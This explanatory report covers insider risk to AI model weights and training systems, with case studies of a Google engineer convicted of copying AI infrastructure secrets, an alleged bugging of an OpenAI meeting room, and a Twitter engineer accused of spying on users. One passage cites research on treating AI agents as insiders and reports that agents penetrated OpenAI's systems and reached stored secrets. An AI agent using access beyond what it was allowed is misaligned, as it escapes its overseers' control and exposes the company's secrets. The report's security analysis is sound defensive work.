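# Insider risk to AI model weights and training systems from broad engineering access

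## What engineers at an AI company can reach

Insider risk at an AI company is the chance that someone with authorized access to its systems, premises or information will use that access to do harm, on purpose or by accident. Insiders include employees, contractors and the staff of partner firms. The risk comes from engineers as well as from the researchers who design and study the models. These engineers run computing clusters, storage and networks, keep the live service going and build products that use it. Some of them can copy or change a model in the course of their ordinary work.

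Engineers could copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that cost, can remove the safeguards, and has no reputation or customers to lose. No one can recall the weights once copies have spread.

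### From the training run to the user

Large developers all take their models through similar stages, but they divide the work differently and publish little about how.

Training runs on thousands of specialised chips at once, each holding part of the model in its memory. Chips fail, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights from which the run can restart. A restart also needs the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. A full checkpoint can therefore take a dozen bytes or more per weight, while the finished model needs one or two. Cluster operators decide which jobs run on which machines, and they log in to machines that malfunction, usually with administrator rights, which generally let them read anything the machine holds in memory or on disk. Network engineers don't need to open these files for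 their work, but they control which machines can connect to each other, and therefore whether there is a network path out of the cluster.

A long training run leaves behind many checkpoints, along with backups and copies at other sites, and storage engineers administer the systems that hold them all. An old checkpoint is easy to forget and may still be a very good model, which is presumably why Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, want companies to count the people who can reach the weights of retired models too. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, co-leader of an industry task force on the highest of the research institute RAND's five security levels, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

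Before release, the company tests the model and trains it further, and every team that does so needs a working copy or a connection to one. Engineers often convert the weights to a coarser number format so that the copy fits on fewer chips, which also leaves a thief with less data to copy. Some of these copies are "helpful-only" variants, without the public version's safety filters. This stage can last weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, so staff had about six weeks with a stronger model than the public had. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models and the employees who use them often have access to training infrastructure, weights, security controls and private code.

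To answer users, the company copies the finished weights to many groups of servers, often in several data centres. Deployment engineers build the software that does the copying. Site reliability engineers keep the service running, and when it breaks, at any hour, they log in to a live server to find out why. This emergency work is the usual argument for giving them standing access, meaning permission that is always on. Most product engineers use the model through an internal interface, sending text and getting text back. They don't need to read the weights for this work, but they may be able to if the permissions were not set carefully.

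Some of the people who can reach these systems may not work for the AI company. Developers rent much of their hardware from cloud providers, whose administrators run a layer of software below the customer's own, and data-centre technicians replace failed drives and boards by hand. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists discarded electronics, portable devices planted on a server, and vendors' access to critical systems among the ways weights could be stolen. Disk encryption protects a drive that leaves the building, but it does much less against an administrator of the running machine, because ordinary chips compute on decrypted data. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use, is an attempt to close this gap.

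### What each kind of access permits

An engineer's "access" can include at least four separate permissions, which lead to different harms.

An engineer with permission to read the weights can steal them. This is much more powerful than permission to use the model, which the company can log, filter and cut off. Delaney and colleagues single out exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data, because it takes the model entirely out of the developer's control, and the new holder can then train away the safety measures, use the model for AI research or misuse it on a large scale.

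Someone who can change training code or data can sabotage the next model without stealing anything. They could corrupt the data it learns from, the code that trains it or the tests meant to catch faults. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage may be hard to detect and may compound from one generation of models to the next. Thiergart argues that sabotage will matter more as rivals draw level, because a country that has caught up has less reason to steal a model and more reason to slow its competitor, especially if AI systems are by then doing much of the research and a delay of weeks could decide who leads. This argument depends on a forecast of how fast such research would accelerate. Even if the forecast is wrong, it seems right that having a good model does not remove a country's motive to attack someone else's.

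Production access, the ability to read from or change live systems, lets a person interrupt the service, alter its behaviour for every user at once or lock colleagues out. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, locked colleagues out without using any research knowledge. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among its examples: Childs had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over portions of it.

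Engineers can also reach confidential information, such as source code, design documents, plans and what people say in meetings. The charge in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) concerns intercepted speech, not files. Companies probably grant access to confidential information more freely than any other permission, since engineers work faster when they can read one another's code. Thiergart considers algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training cheaper or better, harder to protect than weights. Such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. It can speed up a rival's research, and it shows a would-be saboteur what to target.

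### How long the copying takes

Size is the one respect in which weights are awkward to steal. If a model has $N$ parameters at $b$ bytes each, and the thief's connection carries $r$ bits per second, the transfer takes

$$t = \frac{8Nb}{r}$$

seconds, the 8 being the number of bits in a byte. One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. At 100 megabits per second, about what a decent home connection manages, that is 80,000 seconds, a little over 22 hours.

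Other cases scale from that baseline. For comparison, the table includes some source code that Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. It was around 500,000 lines long (Fortune, 2026), or about 20 megabytes if a line averages 40 characters. The size of the full training checkpoint is calculated at 14 bytes per parameter.

| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
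|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 lines of source code | 20 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | under 0.02 seconds |
| One trillion parameters, half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Full training checkpoint of the same model | 14 terabytes | 13 days | 3 hours |

A 22-hour transfer is long enough for somebody to notice, and an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, can make it take much longer. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, one terabyte takes 100 days. The cap doesn't protect the source code, because the daily limit is 500 times its size.

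A limit on how much data can leave the company's network does not fully protect even the weights. Transfers as large as a full set of weights are routine inside the network, because every new group of servers has to load the whole model, so they look unusual only at the boundary. The engineers who maintain the limit can usually raise it, and a technician with physical access can avoid it by carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized drive that holds a terabyte. Broad access to the network's controls can therefore undo a defence that works well against everyone else.

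### Who the insider might be

US government definitions of insider risk cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", as Pistillo and colleagues stress, so the term does not imply malice. It helps to separate four cases, because a defence against one may be useless against another.

Malicious insiders act on their own account, out of grievance, ideology or a wish for money, while recruited or coerced insiders act for someone else. Hogan Lovells lists extortion and bribes alongside insider threats, and a person under threat may have a spotless record and no complaint against the employer. An intelligence service may also give them money and technical help. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate this risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch.

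Careless insiders can expose internal material without meaning any harm. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released source code. The company attributed this to human error in packaging a release and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, and Fortune reported that the weights were not exposed. A draft announcement of the forthcoming Mythos model had already become public through an earlier mistake, and neither exposure required a break-in.

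An outsider who logs in with an engineer's stolen password or access key is not strictly an insider, but has the engineer's permissions and appears in the company's records under the engineer's name. Background checks don't help here, since the engineer may be trustworthy, and they do little to prevent carelessness. Narrow permissions limit the damage in all four cases, as does requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions (multi-party authorization), because both reduce what any one account can do alone.

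Engineers now give much of their work to AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself, running commands and editing files. An agent doing an engineer's job needs something like an engineer's permissions, so it uses either that engineer's credentials or its own account. If 500 engineers each run four agents, 2,500 actors have access where a staff list shows 500. Each agent adds to the number of actors that could do damage, whether it goes wrong by itself or somebody misdirects it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that organizations should treat such models as insiders, with testing and continuous monitoring to match. They write about US government agencies, but their reasoning largely applies to an AI company too. They also caution that misbehaviour in contrived tests may not recur in real use. Some real cases exist, though. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models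 Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that AI agents penetrated OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

### What is on record

Despite this exposure, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

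Weights had leaked before then. In early 2023 Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week of the announcement someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These leaks fit the finding of no confirmed theft only because the developers had given out the copies themselves. They are still insider cases, but both copies leaked from outside the developer, where its engineers' permissions had no effect.

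The 2026 incidents that sound most like weight theft concern the use of models rather than possession of their weights. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos. One person it interviewed concluded that China must also have breached the model, but that was an inference, and being able to use a model does not give someone its weights. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reported that in September US officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires only the ability to use the copied model.

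In *numbat*, a page on Hugging Face, an anonymous account called burner22 offers what it describes as a checkpoint from the middle of an Anthropic training run, supposedly a compressed copy made by the company's evaluation team. By the uploader's own account, the codename had been public since the March source-code leak, so knowing it doesn't show inside access. The uploader also stresses that the files are internally consistent, but any competent forger could make them so. The page lists only one of the model's 772 pieces. Nothing there ties the numbers to Anthropic, so the claim remains a rumour.

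It is harder to say how reassuring the lack of known cases is. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company can lose its weights without noticing, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic does not seem to treat the question as settled. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

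## Google: an infrastructure engineer who copied AI data-centre secrets

No theft of model weights is on public record, but Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took other AI secrets. He copied more than a thousand internal documents about Google's AI supercomputers while he looked for work in China and then started a company there. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. The case left an unusually full record of what an infrastructure engineer could read and how long Google took to notice the copying.

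Google hired Ding in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software platform that runs Google's data centres, particularly on software for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use. The Wire China describes him as a mid-level engineer, but his job allowed him to read confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models that ran on them. Prosecutors did not state whether he could read any model's weights.

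### What he took

Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, so even by their account, more than nine in ten were confidential but not trade secrets.

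The 105 documents described Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), including its instruction sets and internal specifications. They also covered the machines Google builds around TPUs and GPUs, the software that divides thousands of chips among jobs, and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the seven categories of secrets in the indictment included weights or training data.

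Such designs matter to a rival because buying chips is only part of building a supercomputer. The thousands of chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for one another unless the network and scheduling software are very good. Chinese companies have had another reason to want such designs since late 2022, when US export controls began to cut them off from the best AI chips, forcing them to get more out of weaker ones. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

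It is less clear how much of that head start Ding could have used. MLex reported that Steve Novak, a chip engineer who testified as a defence expert, agreed that some of the information would be valuable to competitors but said nobody could copy Google's data-centre technology from it. One Chinese company raised a related doubt with Ding's recruiter, saying that Google's engineers may not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its infrastructure for itself.

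### His work in China

Ding began talking to the recruiter in August 2020, about fifteen months after he started at Google. In June 2022 Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young software company, offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He accepted without telling Google. That August, Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell colleagues about Google's internal document library and whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job. He evidently understood the distinction, and had already uploaded hundreds of files.

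He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology to build software for managing clusters of AI chips. To get into MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, he named a Google vice president as a referee. Prosecutors said he had set up the email address he gave for this referee himself. At the programme's investor day in Beijing in November 2023, a slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips.

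### Nineteen months from first upload to discovery

The dates below come mainly from the indictment and The Wire China's account of the trial.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Uploaded the first 129 files | Nothing |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and helped Rongshu raise money | Not stated |
| 2 May 2023 | Finished the long series of uploads | Nothing |
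| 19 August 2023 | Uploaded a product video for MiraclePlus from his work laptop | Nothing, though the laptop's logs recorded it |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched his company in Beijing | Nothing for five weeks |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, from China, to a second personal account | The security team spotted the upload |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge in California | Badge records showed him at the office |
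| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator that he had no plans to leave | The investigator closed the case |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | His manager received the email |
| 29 December 2023 | Was still on the payroll | A tip about the Beijing pitch led to a full search of his activity |

Google had data-loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive files leaving the network. It missed the first year of uploads because copying and pasting had removed the information that identified Google as the author, a Google security manager testified (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). Google also logged transfers to personal storage services in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct the uploads, but they did not look until 587 days after the first upload.

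Google's security team did notice a later, much smaller upload of 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, and the team worried that Ding might be about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator who did not know about the earlier uploads, interviewed him by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his own work, then signed a statement that he had deleted everything confidential.

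Google's system was supposed to alert the security team if an employee's account connected from one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another. A former intern of Ding's was scanning Ding's badge while Ding was in China. Prosecutors did not say whether this produced no alert or one that nobody followed up. Door cameras had recorded the intern all along, but Google reviewed the footage only after the tip.

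Closing the case on 8 December proved premature, as Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing six days later. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement. The tip arrived nine days before his flight, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to leave.

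### The defence and the verdict

Information counts as a trade secret only if it is secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it, and the secrecy gives it economic value. Ding's lawyers disputed that Google's information met any of these conditions. In opening statements covered by Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they argued that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that the technology's value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into infrastructure. They compared knowing one document to holding one piece of a large puzzle. They also criticised Google's labelling, saying that some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice while a cartoon was marked confidential.

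Their most damaging claim about security was that over 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. According to the indictment, only employees whose duties related to the subject had access to the secrets. A group of 160,000 can hardly have been chosen by job, though the two descriptions may apply to different documents.

The defence said that Ding took personal notes to remember his work, and "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Prosecutors had no evidence that he forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. To show intent, they relied on his lies to Google and argued that he uploaded more documents when investors wanted more technical detail.

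The jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken* (Miller, 2026) reports that jurors said they based the verdict on the kind of information he took and how he took it. The verdict does not show that Google's access rules were good, because "reasonable measures" is a legal minimum that a company can meet while letting far too many people read a document.

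In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's convictions on seven espionage counts and acquitted him of them. The counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. His uploads ended in spring 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state-linked organizations came from the following autumn. Chhabria found that by then Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

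The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions list included five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

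On this evidence, Ding was an insider acting for himself, with commercial encouragement, rather than an agent recruited and trained by a government. A trained agent would presumably not have advertised experience at Google in a public pitch. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still took nineteen months to discover it, which is mildly alarming.

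### Which controls would have stopped him

Screening at hiring would probably have found nothing, because he began looking for a job in China after he joined Google. Least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their task needs, would have reduced what he could read. But he worked on GPU software and, according to The Wire China, on TPUs too, so he legitimately needed some of the 105 documents. Narrower permissions also slow down honest engineers, who often need to know how a neighbouring system works.

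The most effective single control would have been to block all uploads from work laptops to personal accounts. Google recorded such transfers but evidently did not prevent them. A block would not have depended on recognising a file's contents, so he could not have evaded it by pasting text into a notes application. It would not stop every theft, though. In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three other Silicon Valley engineers with taking processor secrets from Google and other companies, and alleged that they photographed some of the material on a computer screen. Such photographs need not cross the company's network, but copying 14,000 pages that way would have been slower and more tedious than uploading them.

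By December 2023 the remaining controls could only limit the damage. The easiest would have been a rule that an investigator who finds one unauthorized upload must search the employee's older logs before closing the case. Google made that search three weeks later and found the earlier uploads. Checking the door cameras on 8 December would have exposed the badge trick the same day. The suspect's signed statement about deletion gave very little assurance because it depended on his honesty.

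Multi-party authorization would have worked poorly here, because engineers open documents all day and colleagues asked to approve each one would soon do so without looking. It is much better suited to copying weights out of protected storage, which few people should need to do.

### Why documents are weak evidence about weights

Ding's success does not prove that he could have taken a model, partly because the files he copied were much smaller. If each page took up half a megabyte, a high estimate even for pages with screenshots, all 14,000 came to 7 gigabytes, less than one per cent of a one-terabyte set of weights. Over the 346 days from his first upload to the last of the series, that averages about 20 megabytes a day, too little to stand out from ordinary traffic. Even an egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day would have let him take the whole collection in one day.

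Engineers also use design documents and model weights differently. They need to read the documents, and anyone who can read a page can copy it, by hand if necessary. Nobody needs to read weights on a laptop, so a company can keep them on servers that laptops cannot reach. A third of a set of design documents is useful to a thief, while a third of a model's weights is close to worthless. A founder can also pass off what he learned from documents as his own experience, but someone offering a copy of Google's Gemini model would have to explain where it came from.

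The case shows that a well-paid engineer with ordinary access may steal for ordinary reasons, and that a company with extensive logs may not read them in time. Both points apply to any type of file. Ding took no model weights. He was selling his ability to build clusters, and for that he needed designs. Prosecutors did not allege that he ever tried to copy a model, so the case does not show whether an engineer in his position could have copied Google's weights.

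## OpenAI: the alleged bugging of an executive meeting room

In October 2026, nine months after the Ding verdict, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan with secretly recording conversations in a room used by OpenAI's executives. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer whom the company has since fired, pleaded not guilty. No jury has yet heard the evidence, so the account below is allegation. If the allegations are true, he did not need OpenAI's computers to obtain some of its most sensitive information.

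### The alleged recordings

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer, which suggests he built products that use the models and did not run the clusters that train them.

According to the US Department of Justice, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and hidden behind a television, in one of the television's USB ports. OpenAI estimates that someone put it there on about 28 September. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or take part in the meetings.

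*OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its own AI models to identify the device. The link to Alfozan seems to have come from ordinary security camera footage, which showed him near the room on several dates before the discovery. Prosecutors say cameras also filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television after the recorder was in place (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026). OpenAI said the device was designed to evade detection and that the company had evidence he planned to put others elsewhere in the office.

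A second recorder was reportedly found on 5 October. Accounts of that day's camera footage differ. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes it as showing Alfozan planting a device, while The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* describes a still image of him looking behind a television where a device had been placed. Footage of him planting a device would be considerably stronger evidence. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October.

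Investigators also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build such a recorder, with live listening and encrypted storage. They later reported finding hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the local site Focal News, says that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and that prosecutors found AI-generated transcripts he had sorted by date and content.

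These dates conflict, because a recorder installed on 28 September can't have made recordings throughout the month. There may have been an earlier device, or OpenAI's installation date may be wrong. Some of the files may also come from a phone or laptop in meetings he attended. That would matter legally, because US federal law generally lets a participant record a conversation, although California law generally requires everyone's consent. However, prosecutors say he did not attend many of the meetings he recorded.

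OpenAI reported no evidence that Alfozan had taken customer data or source code, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). As reported, neither that statement nor the allegations mention model weights.

### Saudi contacts and the defence's reply

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept speech, which carries up to five years in prison. A jury could therefore convict him without deciding why he did it or whether anyone else heard the recordings. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, although senior officials spoke of national security when they announced the arrest, and the FBI's director called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

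The evidence for a foreign connection consists mostly of messages and travel. Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in the kingdom. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Focal News also reports contacts with the Saudi communications ministry. The day after his arrest, his wife and infant son left the United States on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official had allegedly bought.

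This is suggestive, but much of it has an innocent explanation. Engineers at leading AI companies get many job offers, and a government building up its own AI industry would naturally approach a citizen who worked at OpenAI. An employee with no secret purpose would also wait for stock to vest. ABC News noted in October that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

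His lawyers responded to the travel evidence by saying that he had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for the family more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple meant to spend about two months of paternity leave there. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was due to have a citizenship interview in November. If the original dates are right, the timing of the ticket purchase is a fairly good answer, because it makes the trip look unconnected with the recorder. It is a weaker answer if the recordings began in early September, because he might have booked the flights after he started recording.

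### Bail and the trial date

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first refused bail on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover the entire bond. Tse asked whether it would do so even if the bond were $10 million, and said the offer seemed like a blank cheque.

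The consulate's offer is better evidence of flight risk than of spying, because Saudi Arabia has also paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes in the United States. One of them, a student in Oregon, disappeared in 2017 shortly before his manslaughter trial.

On 17 November, Vince Chhabria, the judge who had sentenced Ding, set the trial for 20 January 2027 after the defence asked for a speedy one. Constantin reports that Chhabria was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. The defence wanted to use Anthropic's Claude to review that evidence, but prosecutors opposed this.

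A week later Tse reversed his decision and granted release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) says Alfozan was to pay half and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, adding that the government did not have one.

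Tse was ruling on a defence motion that said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished and pointed to the audio files. Those files do not necessarily contradict the defence's claim. To prove theft of a trade secret, prosecutors would have to show that Alfozan intended someone other than OpenAI to benefit from it, and a recording of a confidential meeting does not by itself establish that intent.

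On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They argued that his reasons to leave the country were as strong as when Tse first detained him. A federal judge was due to hear the request on 3 December. His lawyer said he was complying with the conditions of his release and was not a flight risk.

### A method that limits on weights do not reach

If the allegations are true, most of the controls that protect weights would have made no difference, because they govern what people can do on the company's computers. An engineer without permission to read any checkpoint could still have hidden the recorder. Multi-party authorization would not have helped either, because hiding a recorder doesn't require any action on a computer system.

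An egress limit would have failed twice over. A device with its own memory card sends nothing through the company's network, and the recordings would be small enough to pass under a limit in any case. Speech compressed to 64 kilobits per second takes up

$$\frac{64{,}000 \times 3{,}600}{8} = 28.8 \text{ million bytes}$$

an hour, or about 29 megabytes. A hundred hours of meetings come to 2.9 gigabytes, well within a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. As transcripts, at 150 words a minute and six bytes a word, the same hundred hours shrink to about 5 megabytes.

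Transcription probably matters more than storage. Somebody used to have to listen to the recordings in full, though most of what people say in meetings is useless to a thief. Software can now turn the recordings into text and pick out the passages on a given subject. If Alfozan did sort his transcripts by date and content, as prosecutors say, one person with a full-time job could handle as much material as once required a small staff.

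Long-established physical security controls apply to this method. A company can put a lock on the room that opens only for people on a list, search the room regularly for devices, and cover or remove USB ports that nobody needs. For classified discussions, governments also make everyone leave phones and laptops outside. That would be a considerable nuisance for executives who spend the day in meetings, but a company could limit it to one or two rooms and the most sensitive subjects. OpenAI's rules already barred Alfozan from the executive room. If he went in anyway, either the room had no lock to keep him out or the lock did not stop him.

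The alleged method required a badge for the building. Accountants, caterers and cleaners often have one, so the case provides little evidence about engineers in particular, and cutting engineers' permissions on the training clusters would not reduce this risk. An engineer would still be better able to tell which technical remarks are valuable, and may find it easier to build the recorder, although that advantage shrinks if a chatbot can supply the instructions.

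### Whether tighter systems push insiders towards the meeting room

If a company makes its files and weights very hard to reach, an insider who still wants to take something may target conversations or premises instead, which security specialists would call displacement. Criminologists studying burglary and car theft generally find that blocking one method displaces some of the crime but seldom all of it, and it seems reasonable to expect something similar here.

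How far insiders switch from copying files to eavesdropping should depend on what they are after. Eavesdropping is no substitute for copying weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to read aloud in a meeting. At most it could help a thief find out where the weights are and who looks after them. It is a much better substitute for reading documents, since some algorithmic secrets are short enough to say aloud, and executives discuss plans, weaknesses and negotiations that they may never write down. A company that locks up only its weights should therefore expect a determined insider to settle for secrets that are worth less but easier to get.

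The switch also creates risks for the insider, because somebody can find a hidden recorder and the person who plants it has to walk past cameras. According to the prosecution's dates, nine days passed between the first discovery and the arrest, whereas Google took nineteen months to uncover Ding's copying. That comparison somewhat overstates how well physical security works, because an insider who records only the meetings he is invited to, on a phone in his pocket, leaves no device for anyone to find.

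There is no sign that strong digital controls drove Alfozan to the alleged bugging at OpenAI. The reported allegations do not include a failed attempt to reach the weights, or account limits that led him to the conference room. He may have wanted to hear the executives from the start. Strong digital controls could plausibly drive insiders towards physical methods, and a company should plan for that, but this case would not confirm it even if he were guilty.

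One case also doesn't establish how often such buggings happen. Even if they happened at random and companies caught every one, a single case in some period would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a long-run average of anything from about 0.03 to 5.6 cases per period, a range of more than 200 to one. Companies surely don't catch every one. If they find a fraction $d$ of hidden recorders, one discovery corresponds to roughly $1/d$ in total, which is two if they find half and twenty if they find one in twenty. Nobody outside these companies has a good estimate of $d$, and the companies may not have one either. The only hint that $d$ may be low comes from the September recordings. If prosecutors have dated them correctly, somebody was recording inside OpenAI for weeks before anyone looked behind the television.

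## Twitter: what happens when much of the engineering staff can reach live systems

Twitter, now called X, is probably the best-documented case of broad access going wrong. It gave an unusually large share of its staff access to live systems and to users' private data. US prosecutors have accused one of its engineers of using that access to spy for Saudi Arabia. In 2020 outsiders took over famous accounts by deceiving employees, and in 2022 a former head of security told US authorities that about half the workforce could reach production systems.

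### An engineer and 6,000 users

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had studied computer science in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, joined Twitter in August 2013 as a site reliability engineer. *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), by the FBI agent on the case, alleges that Alzabarah looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users without authorization between 21 May and 18 November 2015, about 5,726 of them in June alone. Saudi police also filed emergency requests with Twitter for the data of at least 33 of these users. Alzabarah has never stood trial, so the claim of unauthorized access remains an allegation, although a Twitter security manager testified at a colleague's trial about the records of Alzabarah's look-ups.

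Alzabarah used an internal tool called Profile Viewer, which showed a user's email address, phone number and IP address (which identifies an internet connection and often reveals a rough location). His job was to keep the site running, which did not involve opening individual accounts. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to the tool, meaning an old permission that nobody had withdrawn. Twitter could apparently have removed that access without making his job harder.

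Alzabarah's recruitment was slow and fairly open. In February 2015 Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, called Alzabarah, took him to dinner and received his CV. Almutairi then posted a photograph of the two of them, saying that Alzabarah was the only Saudi who worked at Twitter. In May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than 12 hours to meet Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Alzabarah had not opened any user's private data since February. A week after the trip he looked up @mujtahidd, an anonymous critic of the royal family with over a million followers, and opened no other account that day.

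Binasaker seems to have received the results quickly. On 6 June Alzabarah opened four accounts within half an hour, and less than five hours later Binasaker saved a note about the same four people in his email. The note gave one man's likely age, his type of phone and when he had last logged in. On another day Saudi authorities filed emergency requests for two accounts hours after Alzabarah had looked them up, and Twitter granted both. The requests may have given the authorities an official source for information they already had.

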